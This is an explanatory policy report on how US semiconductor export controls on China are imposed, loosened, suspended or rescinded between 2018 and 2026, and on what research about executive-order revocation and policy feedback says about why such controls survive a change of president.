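# Why US Semiconductor Export Controls Survive or Fall When the Presidency Changes Hands

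## What are the US chip export controls, and what counts as one lasting?

United States semiconductor export controls restrict foreign sales, above all to China, of advanced computer chips and the machines and software needed to make them. They require a government license before certain items, software or technology can go abroad or to a named party. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The first Trump administration used this power against China's chip industry mostly by blacklisting companies. The Biden administration restricted whole classes of chips and machines. The second Trump administration has tightened some controls and loosened others.

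Most of these restrictions outlasted the administration that imposed them, but BIS's 2025 restriction on chip-design software lasted only about five weeks. Explaining the difference requires knowing how a control works and defining "outlasted".

### The chips and the few firms that make them

Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. At the end of 2024, a state-of-the-art AI data center could have as many as 100,000 GPUs and cost billions of dollars, and industry leaders were already discussing sites with a million GPUs, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The government's stated worry is military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the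 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argues that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

Very few companies can supply this hardware. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. To print the finest circuits, a chipmaker needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Allen and Goldston (2025) note in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* that only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The Dutch government blocks their export to China, which in principle should keep Chinese firms from making chips of the two most advanced generations, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*.

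The US government can stop an Nvidia sale with an ordinary domestic rule, but to stop a sale by TSMC or ASML it needs either an allied government's help or a rule that applies outside the United States.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose a US firm wants to ship Nvidia H200s, a data center chip from 2024, to a cloud company in Shanghai. The firm first classifies the product on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled goods, where advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. It then checks whether exporting to that destination requires a license. For most goods, exporters do this by looking up the code and destination on a country chart that BIS publishes. This class of chip requires a license when the buyer is in China.

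The firm must next check the buyer. BIS's guide for exporters directs it to a consolidated screening list, which includes the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a license that BIS often refuses. The firm must also consider how the buyer will use the chips, since some uses (weapons work, certain supercomputers) require a license even if the buyer is not listed. If the sale needs a license and no exception applies, the firm files an application through BIS's online system.

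BIS judges each application by a standard called the license review policy. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to ship H200 chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review if the exporter certifies that it meets a long list of conditions. Among other conditions, shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and they may not delay any US order. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. BIS and other agencies then approve or deny the application.

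That January, BIS rewrote a few paragraphs of its review policy so that it could approve H200 exports to China that it would almost certainly have refused before. The chip's export control code and the license requirement did not change. More generally, CSIS points out that what officials describe as a ban is a license requirement plus a presumption of denial. BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual applications despite that presumption.

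### Items, names and foreign-made goods

BIS has three main types of control, which cover specific items, named parties, and foreign goods made with American technology. Allen and Goldston also count controls on end uses and on services, such as the 2022 rule that requires Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China.

Item controls on AI chips use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. BIS set the threshold for restriction at 4,800 in October 2022. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold.

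Chip designers can also build products that fall just below a published threshold. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that could exchange data with each other at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and Nvidia promptly sold China the A800, an A100 with that speed cut to 400. BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It also added a lower performance threshold of 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. BIS may have feared that Chinese companies would use weaker chips in larger numbers, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University.

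The license thresholds are easy to confuse with the limits in the review policy. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, reports that the H200 exceeds the export control threshold by almost ten times. It must mean the 1,600 threshold, because ten times 4,800 would be far above 21,000, the ceiling for case-by-case review, and BIS gives the H200 as an example of a chip below that ceiling. The H200's performance is therefore high enough to require a license, but not high enough for BIS to presume it will refuse one.

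Controls on named parties are simpler. BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and exporters have needed licenses to supply it since. The weakness of such controls is that they are tied to the listed company's name. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended listed companies' restrictions to firms they own by 50 percent or more.

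The remaining tool is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories depend on American machines, so in 2020 BIS could bar TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, although neither company is American and the chips never entered the United States. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with US equipment. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world. BIS exempted exports from countries that apply equivalent controls of their own, so the US can also use the rule as a bargaining tool.

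### Two meanings of survival

A restriction has formal survival if it is still in the regulations or statutes. It has effective survival if BIS still enforces it and it still blocks roughly the transactions it was written to block. A restriction can remain in the regulations or statutes even when it no longer blocks any of those transactions.

Suppose a rule requires a license to sell any chip above a certain score to Country X, with a presumption of denial. In the first year, exporters apply to ship 200,000 chips and BIS refuses every application. Under a new president, BIS keeps the threshold, the country and the license requirement but moves to case-by-case review, and the next year it approves 180,000 of the 200,000 chips requested. The rule now barely restricts trade, even though the text of the license requirement hasn't changed.

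A control should be judged by whether it blocks what BIS wrote it to block, which is often less than headlines suggest. Between November 2020 and April 2021, which spanned a change of president, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei, which was already on the Entity List, and to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which BIS added to the list in December 2020. That total may make the controls look weaker than they were. A license permits a shipment that may never happen, and the review policy for Huawei restricted 5G technology but not 4G, so some of the approvals may have covered items the control was never meant to stop.

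Low sales to China also don't prove that a US control is working. In July 2026, months after the H200 rule, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same product family in a single quarter, but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing has its own reasons to keep American chips out, and it had raised security concerns about an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, as soon as Washington approved it. If the buyer's government stops the sale, the US restriction has not survived in any useful sense.

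The rule also did not cover renting out computing power, which BIS had said in 2009 is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in a third country, even while the ban on shipments stayed in place. BIS did not act against this until November 2026, when it introduced a license requirement for chips going to data centers that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 750 H200 chips.

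Effective survival can also erode without anyone deciding to weaken the controls. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies on exporters to police themselves. CSIS heard from industry sources that SMIC, Huawei and others had obtained US equipment through shell companies. Outsiders struggle to measure this. As of August 2025, BIS had not issued its annual public report on trade with China since 2022, so they have to rely on company earnings, testimony and press leaks.

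### Six things that can happen to a control

Between full survival and outright repeal there are several intermediate outcomes, and most of the interesting cases fall there. A control can be:

1. Tightened. In October 2023 BIS widened its chip rule of the year before.
2. Kept. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.
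3. Loosened through license review policy. The requirement to apply stays and approval becomes easier, as with the H200.
4. Suspended. BIS takes the control out of force for a set period. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, stayed the affiliates rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026.
5. Left on the books but not enforced. This happened to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set worldwide, tiered licensing for AI chips and controlled the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of some AI models. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would tell its officials not to enforce the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records.
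6. Rescinded. BIS deletes the text, as it did with most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

Suspension and non-enforcement leave an exporter in different legal positions, though they can feel much the same in practice. The stay of the affiliates rule amended the regulations and had an end date. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months while its non-enforcement was based on a press release. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take.

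The AI Diffusion Rule also shows that a measure's fate can change over time or differ between its provisions. The November 2026 rule that removed most of it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a license exception for manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also added license requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. A count of whole rules would record only a repeal. Counting provisions takes more work but is more accurate, because it also records the two survivals and the tightening.

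### Main measures, 2018 to 2026

Most entries up to August 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service. Several measures are interim final rules, which take effect before BIS considers public comments on them.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | President Trump signs ECRA as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill |
| May 2019 | BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List |
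| May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
| December 2020 | BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List and publishes a list of military end users |
| October 2022 | BIS controls advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the 2022 controls to chips designed to fall just below the threshold |
| December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory, extends the foreign direct product rule to more equipment and lists 140 more entities |
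| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and new due diligence rules for chip manufacturers |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and requires licenses for chip-design software sold to China |
| July 2025 | BIS withdraws the license requirement for chip-design software |
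| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 and AMD MI308 sales to China, with 15 percent of proceeds to go to the US government |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the affiliates rule |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review for China |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad still need a license |
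| November 2026 | BIS rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts remote access to advanced chips |

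## How easily can a president undo an export control?

A president can legally drop a chip control very easily. Doing so doesn't require a vote in Congress or a round of public comments, and the president has little to fear from the courts. Most of this follows from one sentence in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

### What ECRA leaves out

Most federal agencies make and repeal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law. An agency normally publishes a proposal, collects comments, answers them in a final version and waits at least 30 days before that version takes effect. Repealing a regulation takes the same steps. People harmed by the decision can then sue, and a judge can strike it down if the agency did not give adequate reasons.

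Section 4821(a) of ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) title, exempts almost everything BIS does under ECRA from the APA's requirements for public comment and a waiting period (section 553) and from its provisions for judicial review (sections 701 through 706). The main exception is for penalties, where a company that BIS wants to fine gets a formal hearing.

ECRA's predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had a similar exemption, and the National Academies noted that no other major export control statute shielded the Commerce Department from APA review. The 1979 act also stated a preference for public comment before new controls took effect, as an older edition of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title shows, but Section 4821 does not. Even the old preference applied only to regulations that imposed controls, so it would not have slowed a president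 who wanted to lift one.

The Commerce Department must still consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the president must still notify one Senate and one House committee before any amendment to the export regulations and explain the change. ECRA sets no minimum notice period and gives neither committee the power to block the change.

### What a court can do

Domestic policy can be much harder to undo than an export control. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) let people brought to the United States as children postpone deportation and apply for work permits. The Department of Homeland Security created it with a memorandum in 2012, and about 700,000 people joined. In September 2017, under a new president, the department issued another memorandum to end it. The Supreme Court threw out that decision by five votes to four in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of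 the University of California* (2020).

The Supreme Court's majority accepted that the department could end DACA but objected to its reasoning. The acting secretary had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the benefits attached to it, nor had she weighed how much people relied on the program. Her successor offered better reasons nine months later, but the Court refused to consider them because judges assess the reasons an agency gave when it acted. The department was free to try again, but it had lost almost three years and the president had seven months left in his term. Ordinary administrative law rarely forbids a president from reversing a policy, but it makes reversal slow, which matters when a term lasts only four years.

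If that standard applied to chips, BIS might have had to defend its January 2026 decision on the H200 in court by showing that it had considered narrower options, such as a lower performance ceiling, and weighed the interests of firms that had planned around the old policy. ECRA did not require it to do either.

Courts still hear one narrow kind of challenge, a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Judge Millett (2022) set out the test in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*. Congress must not have expressly barred all review, there must be no other way to bring the claim, and the agency must have plainly violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". A routine mistake of law or fact isn't enough. Millett repeated an earlier court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", the desperate long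 throw at the end of a football game. FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges over 53 shipments, then argued unsuccessfully that BIS could not hold a courier liable for exports it did not know were illegal.

Eleven days later the same court ruled against a company that had a decent argument from the text. BIS had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List over forced labor. The company pointed out that ECRA's instruction to keep such a list refers to weapons, terrorism, military programs and critical infrastructure, but not human rights. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, answered that ECRA also allows any other action needed to carry out its purposes, which include human rights, unless some law prohibits that action. He added that judges owe the executive extra deference on national security, and doubted that an agency's breach of its own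 regulations could ever support such a claim.

Both companies wanted looser controls. A challenger who wanted tighter ones would face the same test and probably do worse. A critic could argue that selling H200s to China violates ECRA's policy of restricting items that would significantly add to another country's military potential, but the government could reply that the same list of policies calls for keeping American firms competitive in global markets. A judge would struggle to find a clear and mandatory prohibition in a text that includes both aims. Federal courts would also require the critic to show a direct injury, which would be hard because the harm from a looser rule falls mostly on the public at large.

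Some of the limits in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) have no obvious enforcer. For example, ECRA bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application. The August 2025 arrangement to give the government 15 percent of the proceeds from certain chip sales arguably breaks that rule, but the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses.

### Seven ways to undo a control, from quietest to most formal

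| Method | Who must agree | Time needed | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting licenses | BIS, with other departments reviewing applications | Weeks; Congress's target is 30 days | None, unless someone discloses it |
| Private letter to a firm | BIS, after consultation | A day | None, unless the firm discloses it |
| Changed license review policy | BIS, after consultation and notice to two committees | Can take effect at once | Usually a published rule |
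| Announced non-enforcement | BIS and its political superiors | A day | A press release; the rule's text stays |
| Stay | BIS, after consultation and notice to two committees | Can take effect at once | A published rule with an end date |
| Rescinding rule | BIS, after consultation and notice to two committees | Can take effect at once; drafting may take months | A published rule |
| Statute | House, Senate and president, or two-thirds of both houses | Months or years | Bills, debates and recorded votes |

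Licensing is the easiest place to hide a change of policy. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, says that BIS reviewed 32,993 applications to export physical goods in 2019, approved about 85 percent, denied about 1 percent and returned most of the rest without a decision. The denial rate is low partly because exporters don't apply when they expect a refusal. A more lenient policy toward one group of buyers would barely change these totals. ECRA also requires officials to keep applications and licenses secret unless the commerce secretary decides that disclosure is in the national interest.

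The chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can demand licensing records, so the party out of power always has someone who can ask for them. But members may not publish what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy harms the national interest.

ECRA lets BIS impose a control without publishing a rule, by sending a company a letter saying that it needs a license for some export. BIS restricted chip-design software this way in May 2025 and lifted the restriction with more letters. The public found out because the companies disclosed it. A letter can't cancel a requirement in the published regulations, though, so BIS can use letters mainly to undo controls that began as letters.

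A change to the license review policy is more visible, since BIS normally has to amend the regulations, as it did for the H200. Officials could also keep the wording and approve more applications under it, because a "case-by-case" standard allows them to approve nearly everything or nearly nothing.

Announcing that a rule won't be enforced is fast, and because it doesn't amend the regulations, it doesn't trigger the notice to the two committees. But it is also the method exporters can trust least. Civil penalties under ECRA can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can impose some of them on firms that did not know they were breaking the law. A company that ships chips in reliance on a press release could be penalized if this administration changes its mind or the next one pursues past shipments. A cautious company might therefore keep complying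 with the rule even after BIS says it won't enforce it.

Export controls differ least from other regulation when an administration declines to enforce them. Courts normally don't review an agency's decision not to pursue a violation, even when the APA applies. The Supreme Court could review the end of DACA because the program gave people access to work permits and benefits as well as holding back enforcement.

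A stay gives exporters more certainty. The one-year stay of the affiliates rule, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), took effect the day BIS filed it for publication. BIS wrote it so that the restrictions would return automatically unless the agency made a second decision. In November 2026, one official signed a document of a few pages, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which postponed their return to January 10, 2027.

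Rescission takes longer mostly because officials have to write the new text and settle disagreements among departments. BIS deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule eighteen months after announcing its end, although ECRA did not require that wait. BIS made the change in November 2026 through a 132-page interim final rule, issued without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The same rule also imposed new restrictions, so a president who quickly drops a control can't stop a successor from restoring it just as quickly.

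The Entity List is a little harder to undo. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, Treasury departments decides who is on it. Under BIS's regulations, the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. Listed companies complain that the process is slow and opaque. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment, urges the committee to give them factual reasons and a more realistic timetable for removal requests. The unanimity rule lets one department hold up a routine request from a Chinese company, but it constrains a president much less, because the president appoints the heads of all these departments and can have BIS rewrite the rule.

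### When the controls depended on an annual signature

For most of the quarter century before ECRA, the whole export control system was easier to end than any single rule is now. Congress had always put expiry dates on its export control statutes, and from the 1970s it often failed to renew them in time. Each time, the president kept the regulations in force with emergency powers. Fergusson and colleagues found that from 1994 to 2018, the controls relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for all but ten months in 2000 and 2001. This law lets a president regulate foreign trade after declaring a national emergency.

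An emergency of this kind ends after a year unless the president renews it. From August 2001, when the 1979 act expired for the last time, the legal basis for BIS's controls therefore depended on the president renewing the emergency every summer. Any president could have ended the system by letting the emergency lapse, but each one renewed it, including those who took office in 2009 and 2017.

The renewals of the emergency are some evidence that controls can last without legal protection. But letting the emergency lapse would have freed exports useful for nuclear weapons and missiles along with everything else, and no president was likely to want that. The renewals are therefore weak evidence of whether a president would keep a particular restriction on a particular kind of chip.

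ECRA has no expiry date, and it kept every existing export regulation in force until someone modifies or revokes it. As a result, controls now continue if a president does nothing. This protects controls that a new administration has no strong feelings about or that officials haven't yet reviewed, but not those that the president wants to remove.

(Presidents still renew the 2001 emergency, because a few sanctions provisions of the 1979 act depend on it, as the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024) explains. A U.S. House of Representatives document with the same title records another renewal in August 2026. The chip controls no longer need it.)

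### What changes if Congress writes the control itself

ECRA requires the president to control exports but leaves the choice of items almost entirely to the executive. It does not name a chip, a performance threshold or a Chinese company. BIS added all of those by regulation and can remove them.

Some members of Congress have proposed a law that would instead order the commerce secretary to deny licenses to export chips above a certain score to China. A president who wanted to allow H200 sales there would then need a new law, which takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Issuing the license anyway would violate the kind of clear, mandatory command that courts look for in an *ultra vires* case, although someone would still need standing to bring one.

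ECRA already contains a few provisions like this. BIS must deny a license for activities that would materially contribute to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. For countries that the State Department has found to support terrorism, three congressional committees must get 30 days' notice before BIS issues certain licenses. To withdraw that finding, the president must either certify that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, or report to Congress 45 days ahead that its government has not supported terrorism for six months. Congress did not attach similar conditions to chips for China, although it could have.

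Even a control required by statute can be easy to weaken. ECRA requires BIS to demand a license for exports of "emerging and foundational" technologies to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. A president can't repeal that requirement, but the executive decides which technologies are on the list, BIS can write exceptions, and the provision doesn't stop BIS from granting every license. The statute therefore protects the control's formal survival by making exporters apply, but its effective survival depends on BIS.

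Waivers have a similar effect. If the imaginary chip law allowed sales that the president finds to be in the national interest, the president could get around it with one signature. Expiry dates are another weakness. Congress agreed on the need for controls but still let the 1979 act lapse because it did not pass a renewal in time. A statute also cannot make BIS hire inspectors or open investigations. A president who dislikes a statutory ban can enforce it halfheartedly, and the courts will rarely intervene.

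A good argument against putting thresholds into law is that they would be harder to update. Nvidia answered the 2022 rule with a chip just below one of its limits, and BIS needed a year to close the gap by regulation. Congress might have taken much longer. A fixed threshold also makes less sense as chips improve. A statute that stops presidents from weakening a control will usually limit their ability to update it.

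### How much of the survival the law explains

The legal ease of undoing an export control probably explains little about whether it survives, because nearly every measure since 2018 has rested on the same statute, with the same exemptions. Huawei has been on the Entity List for more than seven years, while the restriction on chip-design software lasted five weeks, even though the legal conditions barely differed.

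Some chip controls are slightly easier to undo than others. Withdrawing a few letters is simpler than getting several departments to agree on a delisting, and a control written by Congress would be harder to remove than either. If most chip controls were statutes, the law might explain much of why they survive or fall. But most are not, so the differences amount to some extra paperwork and a few more officials to persuade.

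Easy procedure may even make some controls less durable. Because BIS can issue a rule without first publishing a proposal, it often hears from angry companies and foreign governments after the rule is in force, when it can satisfy them only by weakening or withdrawing it. BIS may therefore impose and then withdraw some restrictions that public comment would have softened or stopped, which would raise the number of reversals even if presidents' goals stayed the same.

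A control lasts under these conditions because the people who could remove it want to keep it, don't care enough to act, or expect removal to have non-legal consequences that would hurt them. Three administrations have had the power to take Huawei off the Entity List, and none has done so.

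## What does research say about why executive policies survive a change of president?

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' executive orders in place. These orders are written instructions telling the executive branch how to carry out the law, and a new president can legally revoke any of them with a signature. They are therefore a good way to study why policies last when the law doesn't protect them.

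This research is of limited use for understanding chip controls because BIS acts through regulations, letters and licensing decisions, none of which appear in datasets of executive orders. The datasets also miss some of presidents' own directives. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism*, which covers 1946 to 2020, finds that presidents facing a Congress held by the other party turn to memoranda and other less visible instruments.

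### How often presidents revoke executive orders

In *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (Good Authority, 2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee counted 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Barack Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508 of them. Only 5 percent of the reversals came in a president's first 30 days, and 14 percent in the first 60. A change of party made little difference. Presidents who took over from the other party reversed an average of 7.8 orders a year, compared with 7.1 for those who took over from their own.

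Two other sources give much higher rates. Lowande and Poznansky examined about 6,500 orders in *Executive Action that Lasts*. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* covers 2,951 orders after leaving out ceremonial ones, such as those creating medals and flags.

| Source | Orders | Period | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Authority | 4,244 | Truman to Obama | 12 percent |
| Lowande and Poznansky | about 6,500 | 1937 to January 2021 | about 25 percent |
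| *Between Two Fires* | 2,951 | 1955 to 2013 | 33 percent |

Part of the gap comes from a single 1986 document in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders. Pfiffner and Lee count no more than 64 reversals for any president, so they must have left it out. *Between Two Fires* also defines revocation more broadly, to include orders that a later order replaced in substance.

*Between Two Fires* puts an order's average chance of revocation at about 1.1 percent a year. That average includes many old, forgotten orders, and newer ones are more likely to be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky put the chance at 11 percent during the next full presidential term after an order is signed.

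Most executive orders are routine, and many stay in force on paper long after they have done their job. An order that set up a commission in 1962 can remain in force decades after the commission's last meeting. Chip controls are costly, contested and in daily use, so a president has more reason to review them. The 89 percent survival rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of a new chip control's chance of surviving the next president. But the base rates do show that new presidents don't normally revoke executive policies wholesale.

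### Which political conditions make revocation likely

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis to study revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. This method estimates the risk that an order will end in each year it remains in force, and how that risk changes with circumstances. Thrower argued that an order's lifespan depends partly on features fixed when the president signs it and partly on later politics.

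Thrower found that executive orders last longer when the current president is ideologically close to the one who signed them, and when they rest on firmer authority from Congress. Orders signed under divided government, when the president's party does not control Congress, also last longer. She attributes this to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives their successors less to object to.

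Lowande and Poznansky tried to reproduce these results and found that the dataset was missing 20 revocations and credited 65 others to the wrong president, mostly in years when two presidents held office. Correcting these errors did not change the overall results much. The choice of control variables mattered far more, because adding or dropping them could make most of the political effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent.

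Reagan's 1986 order made the estimates even less reliable, because it accounts for about 23 percent of all revocations in Thrower's original data. Survival analysis normally treats each ending as a separate event, but more than 360 of these endings came from one decision, so the model counts the political conditions of 1986 hundreds of times. If inflation was low that year, for example, low inflation will look like a cause of revocation. Thrower's main effects weaken when she leaves the order out.

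The 1986 order also wasn't a policy reversal in the ordinary sense, because the orders it revoked were ones the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Reagan was promoting deregulation and simpler government, and the record number of revocations brought press coverage for both. Excluding those orders from Lowande and Poznansky's roughly 1,600 revocations would lower the overall revocation rate from about 25 percent to about 19 percent.

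*Between Two Fires* separates revocations from amendments, which change an order but keep it in force. It finds that presidents are much less likely to revoke orders when they have reason to fear a backlash. The odds of revocation are 86 percent lower under divided government than when the president's party controls Congress. They fall by 83 percent when public disapproval of the president rises from 28 to 46 percent. These effects are suspiciously large given how unstable Thrower's estimates were. The data also include 1986, Reagan's sixth year in office. The manuscript reports more revocations late in a presidency and when inflation is low, and both conditions held that year, so Reagan's mass revocation may be affecting these results too.

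The findings on amendments may be more useful for understanding chip controls. Divided government has no clear effect on how often presidents amend orders, but they do so more often when Congress is better able to pass laws in response. *Between Two Fires* interprets amendment as a way to make a modest change without provoking Congress. Presidents are also less likely to revoke, and more likely to amend, orders that concern foreign policy or cite a law from the previous year. Export controls may follow the same pattern.

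But the assumption that amendments are modest doesn't carry over well to export controls. Fewer than 1 percent of amendments between 1949 and 2013 essentially rewrote an order, so revocation is a reasonable marker of large changes in that dataset. An amendment to export controls can be a large change, as the H200 rule of January 2026 was.

Ideological distance is also hard to measure for chip controls. These studies place presidents on a left-right scale, based largely on the positions they take on bills in Congress. That scale may be a poor measure of how a president weighs Nvidia's sales against China's military potential. Two presidents from different parties could hold similar views on chip controls even if they disagree sharply about taxes.

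Another gap is what happens among officials within the executive branch. Thrower acknowledged in the Yale Journal on Regulation that her study dealt with outside constraints and left room for research on this. The omission is serious for export controls because the departments that share the decisions often have different goals.

### When a successor can't restore the old situation

A president may leave a policy alone because revoking it would no longer change much. Lowande and Poznansky call this immutability. For example, the government can't easily get back land it has sold or make published information secret again. Revoking the original order in such cases might still please the president's supporters.

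To test the idea, they sorted orders by whether each order directly released, moved, altered or assigned government property or personnel. Software classified about 63 percent of the orders from phrases in their titles, and the two researchers read the rest. When both independently coded a sample of 200 orders, they agreed on 88.5 percent.

*Executive action that lasts* reports as its main result that presidents had revoked 21 percent of the orders with hard-to-reverse outcomes and 30 percent of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap was about 6.6 points in a model of revocation during the next presidential term that also accounted for political conditions. In the same model, a successor from the other party raised the chance of revocation by about 4.5 points. That effect seemed to come mostly from the easily reversed orders, but the difference in effect between the two groups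 was too uncertain to confirm this.

A policy can keep much of its effect after a later president revokes it. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return certain surplus military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. The Defense Department had no use for much of it and destroyed it. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up old armored vehicles for target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the vehicles were gone and the amount of such equipment in circulation did not noticeably rise.

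Most chip controls are at the reversible end of this scale. A refused license keeps a chip out of China this year, but a new president can approve the same sale next year. The software that sorted orders by title classified continuations of the export control regulations as easy to reverse. It put orders imposing sanctions or freezing foreign property in the other group, which seems to overstate how durable they are, since a president can usually lift sanctions and unfreeze property too.

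Loosening a control is harder to reverse. If BIS approves 100,000 chips and the exporter delivers them to data centers in Shanghai, a later president can restore the restriction but can't recover the chips. They will be useful for several years, though less so as newer models appear. Outcome immutability therefore does little to stop a president from relaxing a strict chip control, but it can keep the next president from undoing some of the effects.

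The historical base rates may also overstate how likely today's executive orders are to survive. Until the early 1950s, more than half of orders directly affected government property or personnel. Since the Reagan administration, the share has been about one in five. Modern orders more often change rules or start a policy process, which makes them more like export controls and easier for a successor to revoke.

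### When a policy strengthens its own defenders

A policy can also survive because of policy feedback, the process by which it changes who has power or interests and so changes its own chance of surviving. Suppose a president opens part of the seabed to oil drilling. Nobody can put the extracted oil back, which is outcome immutability. The companies that built rigs there will also lobby against closing the area, which is policy feedback. The two often occur together, but feedback protects a policy only if somebody is willing to fight for it.

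Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, built a mathematical model of that fight. He places policies on a number line. One interest group wants policy as far left as possible and its opponent wants it as far right as possible. Each spends its resources on influencing politicians. The policy that a president will actually aim for, called the effective ideal point, is

**p + kR − kL**

where p is the president's own preference, kR is the effort of the group on the right and kL is the effort of the group on the left.

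Suppose the inherited policy is at −1 and the new president's own ideal is 2. If the policy's defenders on the left and their opponents make equal efforts, they cancel out and the president moves policy to 2. If the defenders outspend their opponents by 2, the president aims for 2 − 2 = 0, a partial rollback. If they outspend them by 3, the president aims for 2 − 3 = −1 and leaves the policy where it is, even though the president's own ideal is still 2. (Foster formally counts a policy as persisting only if it moves even further in its defenders' direction, which would take a lead of more than 3.)

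In Foster's model, executive actions may also seem easier to reverse than laws because weaker groups rely on them. A president acting alone can move policy only a limited distance, while Congress can move it as far as it likes. Suppose the limit is −1, and both Congress and the next president prefer 2. To get a law that goes beyond −1, the group on the left must pull Congress more than 3 units, which requires a lead of more than 3. A group with that lead is already strong enough to defend the law later. A weaker group has to settle for executive action from a friendly president, and it loses its policy when that president leaves because it is still weak.

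Executive actions tend to go to groups that couldn't have gotten a law passed, so they would fail more often than laws even if they were legally no easier to undo. This is a selection effect. Foster doesn't deny that laws are harder to repeal, but he argues that legal differences can't explain why some executive actions survive a hostile successor.

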